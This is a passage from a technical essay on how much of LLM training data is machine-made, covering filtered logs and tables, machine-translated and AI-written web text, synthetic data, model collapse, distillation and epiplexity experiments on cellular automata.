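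In one check on RefineCode, Huang and colleagues measured the perplexity of samples of the filtered data with a strong language model and inspected the samples at both extremes. They considered very low perplexity a sign that text was too simple to teach anything, and very high perplexity a sign that it had no learnable pattern, and advised filtering out both. But the hashes discussed in the previous section look as random as the random keys to a model that can't compute them, so perplexity can't separate text that nobody could predict from text that a model could predict if it had an ability the measuring model lacks. RefineCode's filters also drop files in which more than 40 percent of the characters are hexadecimal, which would remove most lists of hashes anyway.

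Other teams have made similar choices. *Seed-Coder* (2025) reports that deduplication and other early steps cut the raw volume of its GitHub data by about 98 percent. Its developers then filtered out auto-generated code because the repetitive blocks might make the model rigid. *Common Corpus* (2025) dropped all JSON and CSV files, saved Python error messages, and any file that was at least 75 percent digits. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) applied OpenCoder's filters to its own GitHub files.

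### What a file format reveals about its author

The JSON and XML figures include human writing as well as machine output. Programmers type many JSON files by hand, for example to list a project's settings, and an XML file can contain a novel or the translated labels of a menu. StarCoder's filter favoured short files made up mostly of letters, which roughly describes hand-typed settings files. So the 0.13 percent probably overstates how much machine-made JSON the model saw, and some of the discarded 333 GB was surely human work.

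Machine output also appears in files classed as code or markup. SQL files often contain whole databases that a program exported, and many HTML files on GitHub are manuals that a documentation tool produced. Li and colleagues found MATLAB files that stored large arrays of numbers. RefineCode classes 115 of its 607 file types as data, but these include style sheets and lists of files to ignore, which people usually write.

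The closest thing to a check of authorship was a visual inspection for StarCoder. Eighteen volunteers looked at 50 to 100 files for each of 300 file extensions and judged whether they seemed to be normal human-written code or text, data or generated lines. The project dropped 36 extensions as a result. Because the volunteers judged each extension as a whole, their work doesn't yield a percentage of machine-written text.

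### Tables and logs on web pages

Code is a minority of most training sets. In the 6-trillion-token mix that the Allen Institute for AI used for its open model *Olmo 3* (2025), web pages supplied 76.1 percent of the tokens, academic PDFs 13.6 percent and GitHub code 6.9 percent.

Text from a web page reaches a training set through an extractor, a program that strips out menus, advertisements and layout and tries to keep the main text. jusText, the extractor used for Nvidia's Nemotron-CC corpus, splits a page into blocks and classifies each by its length, its links and how many common words, such as "the", it contains. A table of numbers has hardly any common words. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) found that jusText generally removed tables altogether from sample pages. Trafilatura, used for the FineWeb corpus, tried to keep the rows and columns but sometimes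 lost cell contents. Resiliparse, used for the DCLM corpus, kept the contents, separated by spaces, but sometimes ran columns together.

To measure the effect on a model, they collected pages with genuine data tables, ran each extractor on them, and trained 7-billion-parameter models on a mix of 20 percent table pages and 80 percent ordinary web text. On a test of questions about Wikipedia tables, the model trained on resiliparse's output scored 11.9 percent, compared with 3.7 percent for trafilatura and 1.6 percent for jusText. A model trained on twice as much text but without the added table pages scored 1.1 percent. Adding billions of tokens from table pages extracted with jusText therefore barely raised the score, presumably because jusText had removed the tables.

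Resiliparse keeps the words and numbers in a table but discards the grid, so it scores only 0.02 out of 1 for preserving table structure in *AICC* (2025), while trafilatura scores 0.34. This is consistent with the training results, which suggest that a model gets more from complete contents than from a grid with gaps.

After extraction come rules about what prose looks like. C4, a corpus that Google researchers built in 2019, kept only lines ending in a punctuation mark such as a full stop. The rules that DeepMind wrote for its 2021 model Gopher, which many later corpora adopted, drop a page if fewer than 80 percent of its words contain a letter. Consider a typical line from a server log:

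`203.0.113.7 - - [12/Mar/2025:09:14:02 +0000] "GET /prices.html HTTP/1.1" 200 5120`

The line ends in a digit, so C4's rule removes it. Only four of its ten space-separated words contain a letter, so a page of such lines also fails DeepMind's rule. A page of chess games can fail for the same reason if a space follows each move number, because a third of its words are then numbers.

In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) measured what is left after steps like these. They started with 1.64 trillion tokens of web text extracted with resiliparse. They then applied the filters of an earlier corpus, RefinedWeb, which include DeepMind's letter rule, and removed duplicates, which left 200 billion tokens. A small classifier, trained to imitate a much larger model's judgments, assigned each page to one of 24 formats. One of these, "Structured Data", covers pages made up of many entries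 with a common structure, such as tables, datasheets and JSON or CSV files. It accounted for 2.1 percent of the corpus.

The 2.1 percent figure is a rough measure of structured text. The category also includes glossaries and dictionaries, which people write. Each page gets only one label, so a table in the middle of a news article doesn't count. The classifier agreed with the larger model on about 92 percent of the pages where the larger model was confident, but on only about 80 percent for the format it handled worst. Because the category is so small, even a few mislabelled pages from larger categories would change its total noticeably. Wettig and colleagues classified the pages after filtering, so the figure doesn't measure how much structured text the filters had already removed.

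Many developers then select the pages that a quality classifier scores highest. The share of structured data rose to 2.8 percent with FineWeb-Edu, a classifier that scores educational value, and fell to 1.8 percent with DCLM's classifier, which favors text resembling a set of well-written answers. So this last step doesn't consistently reduce the share of tables. Most of the damage to tables comes earlier, from extractors and rules designed around sentences.

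### Strings that only the tokenizer saw

Text that barely appears in a model's training data can still affect its vocabulary. Developers build the vocabulary before training, by giving the most frequent strings in a sample of text their own tokens. GPT-2's vocabulary includes a token for "SolidGoldMagikarp", the name of a Reddit user who posted very often in a forum where people count upwards together, one number per post. People typed those posts, but most of the content was just the next number in the count. Other strange tokens appear to come from video game logs.

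When users asked later OpenAI models with the same vocabulary to repeat the name, the models often replied with an unrelated word such as "distribute". The usual explanation is that these strings were common in the sample used to set the vocabulary but very rare in the training text, so the models would have barely adjusted those tokens from their random starting values. OpenAI has not released the data that would confirm this, but it fits the general pattern that counters and logs are common in raw text and scarce after cleaning.

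### Program output that developers add on purpose

Some developers now generate program output specifically for training. Meta's Code World Model (*CWM*, 2025), which has 32 billion parameters, learned from records of running programs. Its developers argued that programmers must know what code does as well as what it looks like, and that ordinary training on code covers only what it looks like.

An execution trace lists each line of a program as it runs, with the values of the variables at that point. *Debugging code world models* (2026) includes a short example of a function that adds 1 to its input. The trace shows the call with an input of 3, the addition, a new variable with the value 4, and then the function returning 4. In Meta's format, the program's source code comes first, and three dots replace any value that hasn't changed since the previous step. The model has to predict the next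 line to run and the resulting values.

Meta's team collected Python functions from online sources and generated inputs for them using automatic random testing and a language model. Running the functions on these inputs gave traces for more than 120 million functions. The team added traces from solutions to programming contests and from the test suites of over 21,000 software projects. It also had a language model retell 75 million traces in plain English, and discarded any retelling that ended with the wrong result.

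Another data set recorded 3 million sessions in which a language model tried to fix or complete software by typing commands and reading the computer's responses. CWM trained on both sides of these exchanges, but because the computer's responses were too much alike, the team did not train the model to predict a random half of them. The model still read that half as context.

CWM first trained on 8 trillion tokens of general text and code, then on 5 trillion more in a stage called mid-training. Traces, sessions and related data made up 30 percent of mid-training, or 1.5 trillion tokens, which is about 12 percent of the 13 trillion across both stages. The traces alone make up a smaller share, and the sessions contain a lot of text that a language model wrote.

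The machine output that the field deletes by the terabyte differs from the kind it pays to generate. The deleted files mostly contain results without the program or the inputs that produced them. A model can learn little from a JSON file of prices, for example, except the prices themselves. A trace includes the program and the inputs, so its irreducible loss is close to zero, and each step is small enough that a network might be able to compute it.

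*MidTool* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) excluded log files from its code data, then added 1.8 billion tokens of sessions in which a model uses software tools, about 9 percent of a 20.3-billion-token mix. Language models wrote many of those sessions, so text that looks like a tool's response in such data may not have come from a tool.

### A rough estimate of the share

Nobody has measured what fraction of training tokens have content determined by a program or an instrument. The published mixes allow a rough estimate that excludes machine translation and text written by other models. Olmo 3's mix is a reasonable basis because its main components are public. Applying the 1.8 to 2.8 percent from Wettig and colleagues to its web text assumes that the range still holds under different filters. The fractions of machine-made text in the table are guesses, with ranges kept wide on purpose.

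| Part of the mix | Share of tokens | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages of mainly structured data | 1.4 to 2.1% | A quarter is machine-made: 0.3% | All of it is: 2.1% |
| Other web pages | About 74% | None: 0% | 2% of tokens: 1.5% |
| Academic PDFs | 13.6% | 1% of tokens: 0.1% | 10% of tokens: 1.4% |
| GitHub code | 6.9% | 1% of tokens: 0.1% | 10% of tokens: 0.7% |
| Total | | About 0.5% | About 6% |

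This gives a share of between 0.5 and 6 percent, or about 30 to 340 billion of the 6 trillion tokens. A share near 2 percent seems most plausible, but there is little evidence for narrowing the range. If the share is 2 percent, lowering a model's loss by 0.5 nats on each of these tokens would lower its average loss over all tokens by 0.01 nats. That is 2,000 times the gain from the engine games in the earlier example, though much of this text consists of values that no model could predict any better.

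The share could exceed the range if templated text is counted as machine-made, or if the training mix includes more code or deliberately adds program output. Product pages and lists of links made up 19 percent of the web corpus that Wettig and colleagues classified, and programs assemble many such pages from fixed wording and a database. Counting a third of their text as machine-made would add about 5 percentage points. Code accounts for 14.6 percent of the mix in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), about twice Olmo 3's share, but that would add less than 1 point even in the high case. Execution traces would add much more, and a recipe like Meta's could bring the total to 10 percent or higher.

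The estimate may not apply to the strongest current models. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) notes that even developers who release a model's weights rarely disclose its training data, and that openness is declining. Partial disclosure doesn't help much. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Nvidia sorts its training data into 19 categories, but the largest, which accounts for 49 percent of the tokens in the first phase of training, combines filtered web pages with synthetic ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the data mixes for their leading models. Outsiders can't tell which extractors these companies use, whether they keep the logs and tables that open projects discard, or how many trillions of tokens of execution traces and simulations they generate.

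## Machine-translated and AI-written prose: its share and what predicting it can teach

The filters that discard logs and tables check for signs of ordinary prose, such as full stops and common words. Machine-translated and chatbot-written text has these too, so most of it passes. It is now probably the largest kind of non-human text in many training sets, because it has spread across the web and developers generate trillions of tokens of it for training.

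### Patents and mass translation before chatbots

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) found that patents.google.com supplied more tokens to C4, Google's 2019 corpus, than any other website. The site includes English machine translations of patents filed in other languages. Many older patents existed only on paper, so their text comes from scanning software, which misspells some words and misses others. Some old German patents were scanned and then machine-translated.

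C4 contains about 90,700 patents from the site. About 9,600 of them, or 10.6 percent, came from national offices that require a language other than English, such as Japan's and China's. The number of machine translations could be lower, because some applicants supply their own English text, or higher, because this count leaves out the European Patent Office, which also accepts French and German. Either way, they are a tiny part of the corpus, since 9,600 patents at 10,000 tokens each would supply 0.06 percent of C4's 156 billion tokens.

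Translation was more common on the web as a whole. *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2024) searched crawls from December 2017 to February 2020 for sentences that appeared in more than one language. It found a counterpart in another language for 9.4 percent of distinct English sentences and 17.5 percent of French ones. These figures are not shares of machine translation, because either sentence could be the original, and a person could have done the translation. Of all sentences with a counterpart, 57.1 percent appeared in three or more languages. This is the paper's best-known figure, and it is easy to misread as a share of the web.

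The evidence that sentences found in many languages were machine-translated comes from the quality of the translations. An automatic scorer gave translations an average of 74.5 when the sentence existed in only two languages, and 68.3 when it existed in eight or more. The English sentences in the second group were also shorter and easier for GPT-2 to predict. Thompson and colleagues traced a sample of them to articles on subjects like deciding to be happy or tips for new boat owners. Somebody had apparently written these articles cheaply in English to earn advertising money, then used software to translate them into many languages. Such translations make up a large part of the web in languages with little other text online. A model that predicts them well has learned how an old translation system renders low-value advice.

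Some developers now add machine-translated text on purpose. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) describes training mixes for Indian languages that combine native text with synthetic translations, including English Wikimedia text translated by a system called IndicTrans2. A model trained on these translations can learn facts that few people have written about in the target language, but somebody had already written those facts in English.

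### How much of the web is AI-written in 2026

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) give the most careful estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots, dated January 2019 to August 2026, of Common Crawl, the public web archive behind most open training sets. They counted only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, 58 percent of those in the archive. They drew about 20,000 domains from each snapshot, taking extra care to include the few hundred most central to the web's network of links, then weighted the results to represent all eligible pages.

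A detector called Open Pangram scored every page, and a second one, Binoculars, scored those containing English. Detectors make two kinds of error, and Visokay and colleagues estimated both. Almost nobody published chatbot text before 2022, so they treated flags on older pages as false alarms. To learn how much AI text the detectors miss, they used collections of text whose origin is known. If a detector flags a share $f$ of pages, raises a false alarm on a share $r$ of human pages, and catches a share $s$ of AI pages, then the true AI share is

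$$\theta = \frac{f - r}{s - r}$$

Open Pangram flagged 4.5 percent of English-only pages from before 2022 and caught about 72.5 percent of fully AI-generated English test text. If it flagged 25 percent of a set of English pages, correcting for these two rates would put the true share of AI-generated pages at about 30 percent. The published model makes the same kind of correction, but with error rates that vary by language, page length and type of site.

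By one estimate, about 24 percent of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. It was 11.6 percent on the most central domains, such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, and 27.5 percent on the least central, which include small businesses and personal sites. The two least central of six tiers of domains accounted for almost four-fifths of the increase since December 2021. The share was 29.5 percent on .com domains but only about 6 percent on .edu and .gov.

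The published range of 22.9 to 24.4 percent looks too narrow. By the paper's own calibration, Binoculars did little better than chance on real web pages, so the estimate depends mostly on one other detector. That detector flagged 28.5 percent of pre-2022 pages that mix English with another language, and such pages make up a quarter of the web. It caught only 36 percent of AI text in other languages, and that test text came from 2023 models. If the detector is better or worse at recognising text from newer models, the correction is inaccurate.

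Two other measurements give quite different numbers. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) flagged 10 percent of a random sample of English pages from July 2026 as written with AI. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) looked only at newly archived English pages and classed about 35 percent as AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025.

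| Measurement | Pages covered | Corrected for detector error | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All languages, August 2026 | Yes | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English only, August 2026 | Yes | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, July 2026 | No | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, dated after ChatGPT's release | No | Over a third |
| Dolezal and colleagues | English, newly archived, mid-2025 | No | 35% |

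Newly published pages have a higher share of AI-written text than the web as a whole, since much of the web is older than ChatGPT. The figure for dated pages covers an unusual group, because Bestvater and colleagues at Pew Research Center found a publication date on only 10 to 15 percent of pages.

The gap between 10 and 33 percent is harder to explain. Both figures are for English pages from the same archive, a month apart, and both rely mainly on the same detector. Bestvater and colleagues flagged only about 1 percent of .com pages from 2021, which suggests they used a stricter cutoff and so missed more AI text. Their 10 percent is probably too low, but a threefold gap is also a reason for caution about the corrected figure of 33 percent.

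All of these studies exclude short posts and most social media. In *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) used a deliberately conservative test on long Reddit comments from 2022 to 2024. They found little machine text overall, with monthly peaks of up to about 9 percent in a few communities.

### Why 24 percent of pages is not 24 percent of tokens

Log loss is computed per token, but these surveys count pages. A page with one AI-written paragraph counts as much as a page written entirely by a chatbot, and none of the surveys weighted pages by length.

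Training sets also combine many years of crawls. If the share of AI text rose steadily between the dates that Visokay and colleagues give, it averaged about 6 percent across their 71 snapshots. That is probably too high, since their model's estimate for December 2021, a year before ChatGPT, is about 2 percent. Quality filters could raise or lower the share. They remove many of the small commercial pages where AI text is most common, but they favour the clean explanatory prose that chatbots write by default.

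Editing is a separate problem. If someone writes a page about repairing a boiler and asks a chatbot to tidy the grammar, the person decides what the page says and the chatbot decides some of the wording. Visokay and colleagues put that page in the same category as one that a chatbot invented entirely. One of their test collections contains essays and scientific texts that people wrote jointly with language models. The models supplied a median of 77 percent of the tokens, but the token count doesn't show who had the ideas. Who had the ideas matters more for the imitation ceiling than who chose the wording, because a tidied page contains no ability that its human author lacked.

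### Text that developers generate for training

Developers add far more machine prose on purpose than they pick up by accident. The data firm DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens for Trinity Large, Arcee's 400-billion-parameter open model. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues report in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) that about 6.5 trillion of these came from having a model rewrite good web pages, for instance as questions and answers or in a more instructive tone. Another trillion were multilingual, and 800 billion were code. The model trained on 17 trillion tokens, sampled proportionally from a mix of 20 trillion. If all of the synthetic text went into the mix once, it made up about 40 percent of the mix.

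Nvidia trains its Nemotron models on both real and rewritten web pages. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) lists synthetic versions of its two better grades of web text, and *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) explains that a model generated these from filtered web pages. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, the category that combines the two shrinks from about half of the tokens to 38 percent in the second phase of training. Each mix also contains synthetic instruction-and-answer examples. Other developers reuse Nemotron data. It makes up about 70 percent of the 12.5 trillion tokens in *Motif 3* (2026), so a few generators at Nvidia have influenced other developers' models.

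Trinity's 40 percent is an upper estimate for a single model. Even a quarter of that, 10 percent, would exceed the high estimate of 6 percent for program output and instrument readings in ordinary mixes.

Most of this synthetic text is rewriting, however, in which a person decided the content and a program chose the words, as in machine translation. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) tested how much the rewriting adds by continuing to train one partly trained model on 10 billion tokens of real web text, synthetic questions and answers made from the same collection, or both. The model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 0.373 to 0.440 with the real text, 0.441 with the synthetic text and 0.439 with both. The developers chose the real text, which did slightly better on knowledge and mathematics.

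*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) reports a larger benefit. Its researchers trained models on 21 billion tokens and varied the synthetic share from 10 to 90 percent. The average score rose from 15.1 at 10 percent to a peak of 16.8 between 60 and 80 percent. A baseline trained on ordinary web text scored 13.8, but the natural text in the mixes came from a different web collection, which may explain part of the gap. The rise from 15.1 to 16.8 is better evidence that rewriting helps. Rewriting can help a model learn more from the same facts by presenting them in more useful forms, without adding any facts that people did not know.

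### The generator's ability as the new limit

The best predictor of text sampled from a model has to copy that model's probabilities, including its mistakes. The argument for the imitation ceiling therefore applies to model-written text almost unchanged, with the model in place of the human author. Whether this ceiling is higher or lower than the one for human text depends on which model wrote the text and whether anyone selected its output before publishing it.

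Much of the AI text now on the web came from models weaker than the ones training on it. This does no harm to a predictor at the log-loss optimum, because it can distinguish a 2023 chatbot's prose from a mathematician's and continue each as its author would. But a real network has to use some of its limited capacity to model the chatbot, and it will write like the chatbot whenever a prompt resembles the chatbot's text.

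### Learning from a weaker or equal model

A model that trains on its own unedited samples has nothing to learn from them on average. Write $q(y)$ for the probability it gives to a text $y$. The training step for one sample moves the model's settings in the direction $\nabla \ln q(y)$, and the average of these steps over the model's own samples is

$$\sum_y q(y)\,\nabla \ln q(y) = \nabla \sum_y q(y) = 0$$

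because the probabilities always add up to one. Only chance moves the model, through the particular samples it happens to draw, and chance tends to remove rare things. Suppose a phrase has a one in 1,000 chance of appearing in each document. If the model writes 1,000 documents, there is a 37 percent chance that none of them contains the phrase. A new model trained only on those documents has no reason to expect it, and its own output is even less likely to contain it.

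Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) named this process model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned a language model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia articles, trained the next model on text the first had generated, and repeated the cycle. Perplexity on real text rose over the generations, and the output drifted. Given a passage about medieval church architecture, the ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with tails of various colours. The decline was much smaller when a random 10 percent of the original data was kept in each round.

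Each generation in the main experiment threw away everything written before it, which nobody does with the web. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, kept the old data and added each generation's output to it. They analysed linear regression, where they could calculate the result exactly. If one round of fitting adds an error of $E$, then after $n$ rounds the error is

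$$nE \ \text{ when new data replaces old}, \qquad E\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{9} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n^2}\right) \ \text{ when data accumulates}$$

The second sum never exceeds about 1.64, however many rounds follow, because each new batch is a smaller share of the total data. Similarly, the loss of small language models trained on children's stories rose when synthetic stories replaced the old data, but not when they were added to it.

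Accumulation limits the damage but doesn't remove it. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) showed in *Strong Model Collapse* that, for a regression model, if a fixed share of the data, even 1 percent, comes from a flawed generator, adding more data in the same proportions eventually stops helping. Their model fits a single rule to all the data and can't distinguish synthetic examples from real ones. A language model can often separate them by style, site or date. The result is therefore more worrying for AI text that readers can't distinguish from human text than for text that is recognisably a chatbot's.

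The web differs from all of these experiments because many models write for it and people choose what to post. Dolezal and colleagues consider it an open question whether collapse happens there. They did find some narrowing, in that pages their detector classed as AI were 33 percent more similar to each other in meaning than other pages were, by a standard measure, and much more positive in tone. They found no significant sign that factual accuracy fell as AI text spread. Bestvater and colleagues found that em dashes were about twice as frequent in 2026 as in 2023 on pages published since ChatGPT's release, and a model that trains on these pages will at least learn their style.

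A generator no stronger than the student can still be useful if it works from different input from the student's. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) trained a model to write a new document given a related one from the same collection, then trained on the real and generated documents together, without using a stronger model. A mix of real and synthetic text gave the best results, and scores on most question-answering tests peaked at an intermediate amount of synthetic text. The gain comes from connections between documents that ordinary training had not fully used, so the method helps a model learn more from human text but adds nothing from outside it.

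### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation from a stronger model's output can transfer abilities that the student would struggle to develop alone. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) had its reasoning model write out solutions and used about 800,000 examples to fine-tune a 32-billion-parameter model from another company. The student solved 72.6 percent of the problems from a hard American high-school mathematics competition on the first attempt. The same starting model reached 47 percent when DeepSeek trained it directly with reinforcement learning. Newer models score much higher, but the comparison shows how much a student can gain by predicting a better solver's text.

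The examples contained the full reasoning, so each token was a small step from the one before, but most chatbot text on the web contains only the answer. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned open models on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers. Human raters liked the models' answers, but the models improved little on tests of knowledge and coding, except on tasks that the fine-tuning data covered well. The log loss helps explain this, because a confident tone affects almost every sentence, while a particular fact affects a few tokens.

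Mixing in natural text also seems to help. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) describes about 600 models of up to 3 billion parameters, trained on web text, on synthetic text from a 7-billion-parameter model, or on mixes of the two. With large amounts of data, a mix of one-third rewritten and two-thirds natural text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than natural text alone. Rewritten text alone was no faster than natural text, and training only on invented textbooks gave notably higher loss on many kinds of text. Measuring loss on natural text disadvantages purely synthetic training, though, because a model trained that way never sees how people write. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* notes that distillation studies typically find purely synthetic data more efficient.

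If the teacher has an ability that no person has, the argument about Stockfish's games applies to its output too. But the argument doesn't explain how the teacher acquired the ability, which would still need an original source in a chain of models that only ever predicted each other's text.

### Output that a checker or a search selected

One way for it to enter is selection. Suppose a model attempts a problem many times, a checker discards the wrong attempts, and only the correct ones reach the training set. Write $g(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the generator writes solution $y$ to problem $x$, and let $c(x,y)$ be 1 if the solution passes and 0 if it fails. The log-loss optimum for the filtered text is

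$$q^*(y \mid x) = \frac{g(y \mid x)\,c(x,y)}{P(x)}, \qquad P(x) = \sum_y g(y \mid x)\,c(x,y)$$

where $P(x)$ is the generator's success rate. A predictor at this optimum gives no probability to wrong solutions, so its samples are right every time, even if the generator was right once in a hundred attempts. The checker has added information that the generator didn't have.

Learning this reduces the loss only modestly. On the filtered solutions, the generator's expected loss exceeds the optimum by exactly $\ln(1/P)$, which is 4.6 nats per solution for a success rate of 1 percent and 13.8 nats for one in a million. Over a 1,000-token solution, 4.6 nats is less than 0.005 nats per token. The student might also need as much computation to find a solution directly as the generator needed for all its attempts, but a network can do only a fixed amount of computation per token.

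Still, training on selected model output works in practice. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had GPT-J write out its reasoning on commonsense questions, kept the reasoning that led to the right answer, trained the model on it, and repeated the process several times. When the model failed, they told it the answer and let it write a justification. Its accuracy rose to 72.5 percent, compared with 60 percent for the same model trained on the answers alone, and nearly matched a fine-tuned GPT-3 about thirty times its size. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) found that even an imperfect checker could prevent the decline caused by training on unselected model output in two tasks, a matrix calculation and news summaries. People who publish the best of several chatbot drafts are also imperfect checkers, so the AI text on the web is probably a little better than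 what the models write on average.

Selection becomes far more powerful with a long search and a reliable checker, as in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. One AI result from November 2026 was a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers. A research system built around a language model found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026). Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that the proof has a certificate from the proof-checking program Lean.

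These proofs are now on the web, where future models will train on them. When a model found each one, no person had been able to write it, even with a computer. The systems that found them also relied on reinforcement learning, long searches and repeated checking, so the proofs don't show that predicting human text produced the ability. A future model can lower its loss on a published proof by memorising it, as it can with the factors of RSA-896, without learning how to find new proofs.

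## What a model with limited computation learns from program output

A model can't memorise what a program will print for inputs that never appeared in training, the way it can memorise a proof that many web pages reproduce, so it has to do some of the program's computation to lower its loss. A predictor at the log-loss optimum does all of that computation, but a trained network has limited computation, and on some output it never does better than random guessing.

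### Layers, weights and examples

Most language models are transformers, networks that pass every token through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer can use all the earlier tokens at once, but it needs the output of the layer below. A model with 100 layers can therefore do only about 100 sequential rounds of computation before it gives probabilities for the next token, however long the text is. If a computation takes thousands of steps that each depend on the previous result, and the text shows only the final result, the model has to find a shortcut or predict that result without computing it.

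The network also has a fixed number of weights to store its shortcuts and a limited number of examples from which to find them. Even a very short rule can require too many examples. Suppose a program reads a string of bits and reports whether a secret subset of them contains an odd number of ones. Finzi and colleagues cite a 2018 proof by Raz that finding the subset takes exponentially many random examples unless the learner's memory grows at least as fast as the square of the number of bits.

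### Structure and noise for a limited observer

To measure how much of a data set such a learner can use, Finzi and colleagues start from the two-part description, an older idea in statistics. A sender can first transmit a program that assigns a probability to every possible file, then the extra bits that identify the actual file. With a good code, the second part takes about as many bits as the program's total log loss on the file.

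Suppose a file contains a million bits, 90% of them ones, in random order. A program that assigns ones and zeros equal probability is very short, but it leaves a million bits to send. A program that assigns ones a probability of 0.9 might be 50 bits longer, but it leaves only about 469,000 bits to send. A program that lists the position of every zero leaves nothing to send, but the list adds as many bits to the program as it saves. The best description has the smallest total of program length and bits left to send.

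Finzi and colleagues add a time limit. Let $\mathcal{P}_T$ be the set of programs that can compute their probabilities, and draw samples from them, within $T$ steps. Then for a data set $X$,

$$P^* = \arg\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_T} \Big\{ |P| + \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 \tfrac{1}{P(X)}\big] \Big\}, \qquad S_T(X) = |P^*|, \qquad H_T(X) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 \tfrac{1}{P^*(X)}\big]$$

where $|P|$ is the length of the program in bits. The length of the winning program, $S_T$, is the epiplexity, the amount of structure an observer with that much time can extract. What stays unpredictable even to the winning program, $H_T$, is the time-bounded entropy. Random bits have high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. A file that repeats "01" forever has little of either.

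Both quantities depend on the amount of data. For a 60-bit file, including the 0.9 would make the program 50 bits longer but shorten the encoded data by only about 32 bits, so the program without it would give the shorter total.

Nobody can search through all programs, so in practice Finzi and colleagues consider only neural networks and estimate the epiplexity from the training curve:

$$S \approx \sum_i \big(\ell_i - \ell_i^{\text{final}}\big)$$

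Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on the $i$-th training token when the network first meets it, and $\ell_i^{\text{final}}$ is the finished network's loss on the same token. The sum is the area between the loss curve and its final level. If the loss falls in a straight line from 5 bits to 3 over a billion tokens, the area is a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. The area is almost zero for random data, because the loss stays flat, and for trivial data, because the loss drops immediately. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Su, Potapczynski and colleagues, 2026) uses a running version of this estimate to choose a network's next training data.

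The loss-curve estimate is a heuristic. It subtracts one upper bound from another, which doesn't give a bound, and the program it implies isn't guaranteed to run within the time limit. Finzi and colleagues also use a stricter method that takes two to ten times as long. They train a second network on samples from the first and add up the divergence between the two at every step. The loss-curve estimate is usually several times larger, but the two methods tend to rank similar data sets in the same order, so the rankings are more reliable than the sizes.

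### Three short programs

Rule 30 is one of 256 programs called elementary cellular automata, which repeatedly update a row of cells. Each cell holds a 0 or 1, and its new value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. The programs differ only in the new value they assign to each of the eight possible combinations of these three values, so eight bits specify a rule. All 256 programs are equally short and take the same amount of computation to run.

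Finzi and colleagues took rows of 64 cells, ran a rule on them for 48 steps, and trained transformers of up to nine layers to predict the last row from the first, without giving them the 47 rows in between. The measurements cover 100 million tokens of final rows for each rule.

Under Rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value. After 48 steps the reversals cancel, leaving the original row shifted 48 places to the right. The networks learned to copy it almost immediately, and both the epiplexity and the time-bounded entropy were small.

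Rule 30 also starts from the left neighbour's value, but flips it whenever the cell itself or its right neighbour is 1. The networks made no progress on Rule 30. The final rows had close to the maximum time-bounded entropy and no measurable epiplexity, like random bits. But the first row fully determines the last, and a laptop can compute the last from the first with 3,072 cell updates in far less than a second.

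Rule 54 produces small patterns that travel through a regular background and change when they collide. A network that recognises the patterns and learns their speeds can predict much of the last row without computing every step. The loss kept falling slowly with more training. The data had moderate time-bounded entropy and by far the most epiplexity of the three.

How much a model learns from a program's output depends more on whether the program's computation can be shortened, exactly or approximately, to fit in the model's layers than on how long the program is or how much computation it takes to run.

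Networks can also learn Rule 30 when it runs for fewer steps. After four steps a cell depends on nine of the starting cells, which can form 512 patterns, and after eight steps it depends on 17, which can form 131,072. The networks that Finzi and colleagues trained on these two cases reached the lowest possible loss. After 48 steps every cell depends on the entire starting row, which can take $2^{64}$ forms. Finzi and colleagues also wrote one update of the rule as a program in a small language designed to express what transformers can compute, so a transformer could in principle hold the rule itself. The trained networks could have reached the lowest loss on four or eight steps either by applying the rule repeatedly or by recognising patterns that they had seen many times.

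*Learning Elementary Cellular Automata with Transformers* (2024) reports a similar limit. Its networks inferred rules and predicted the next row accurately, but did worse at predicting a row several steps ahead without the rows in between. Deeper networks did better at this.

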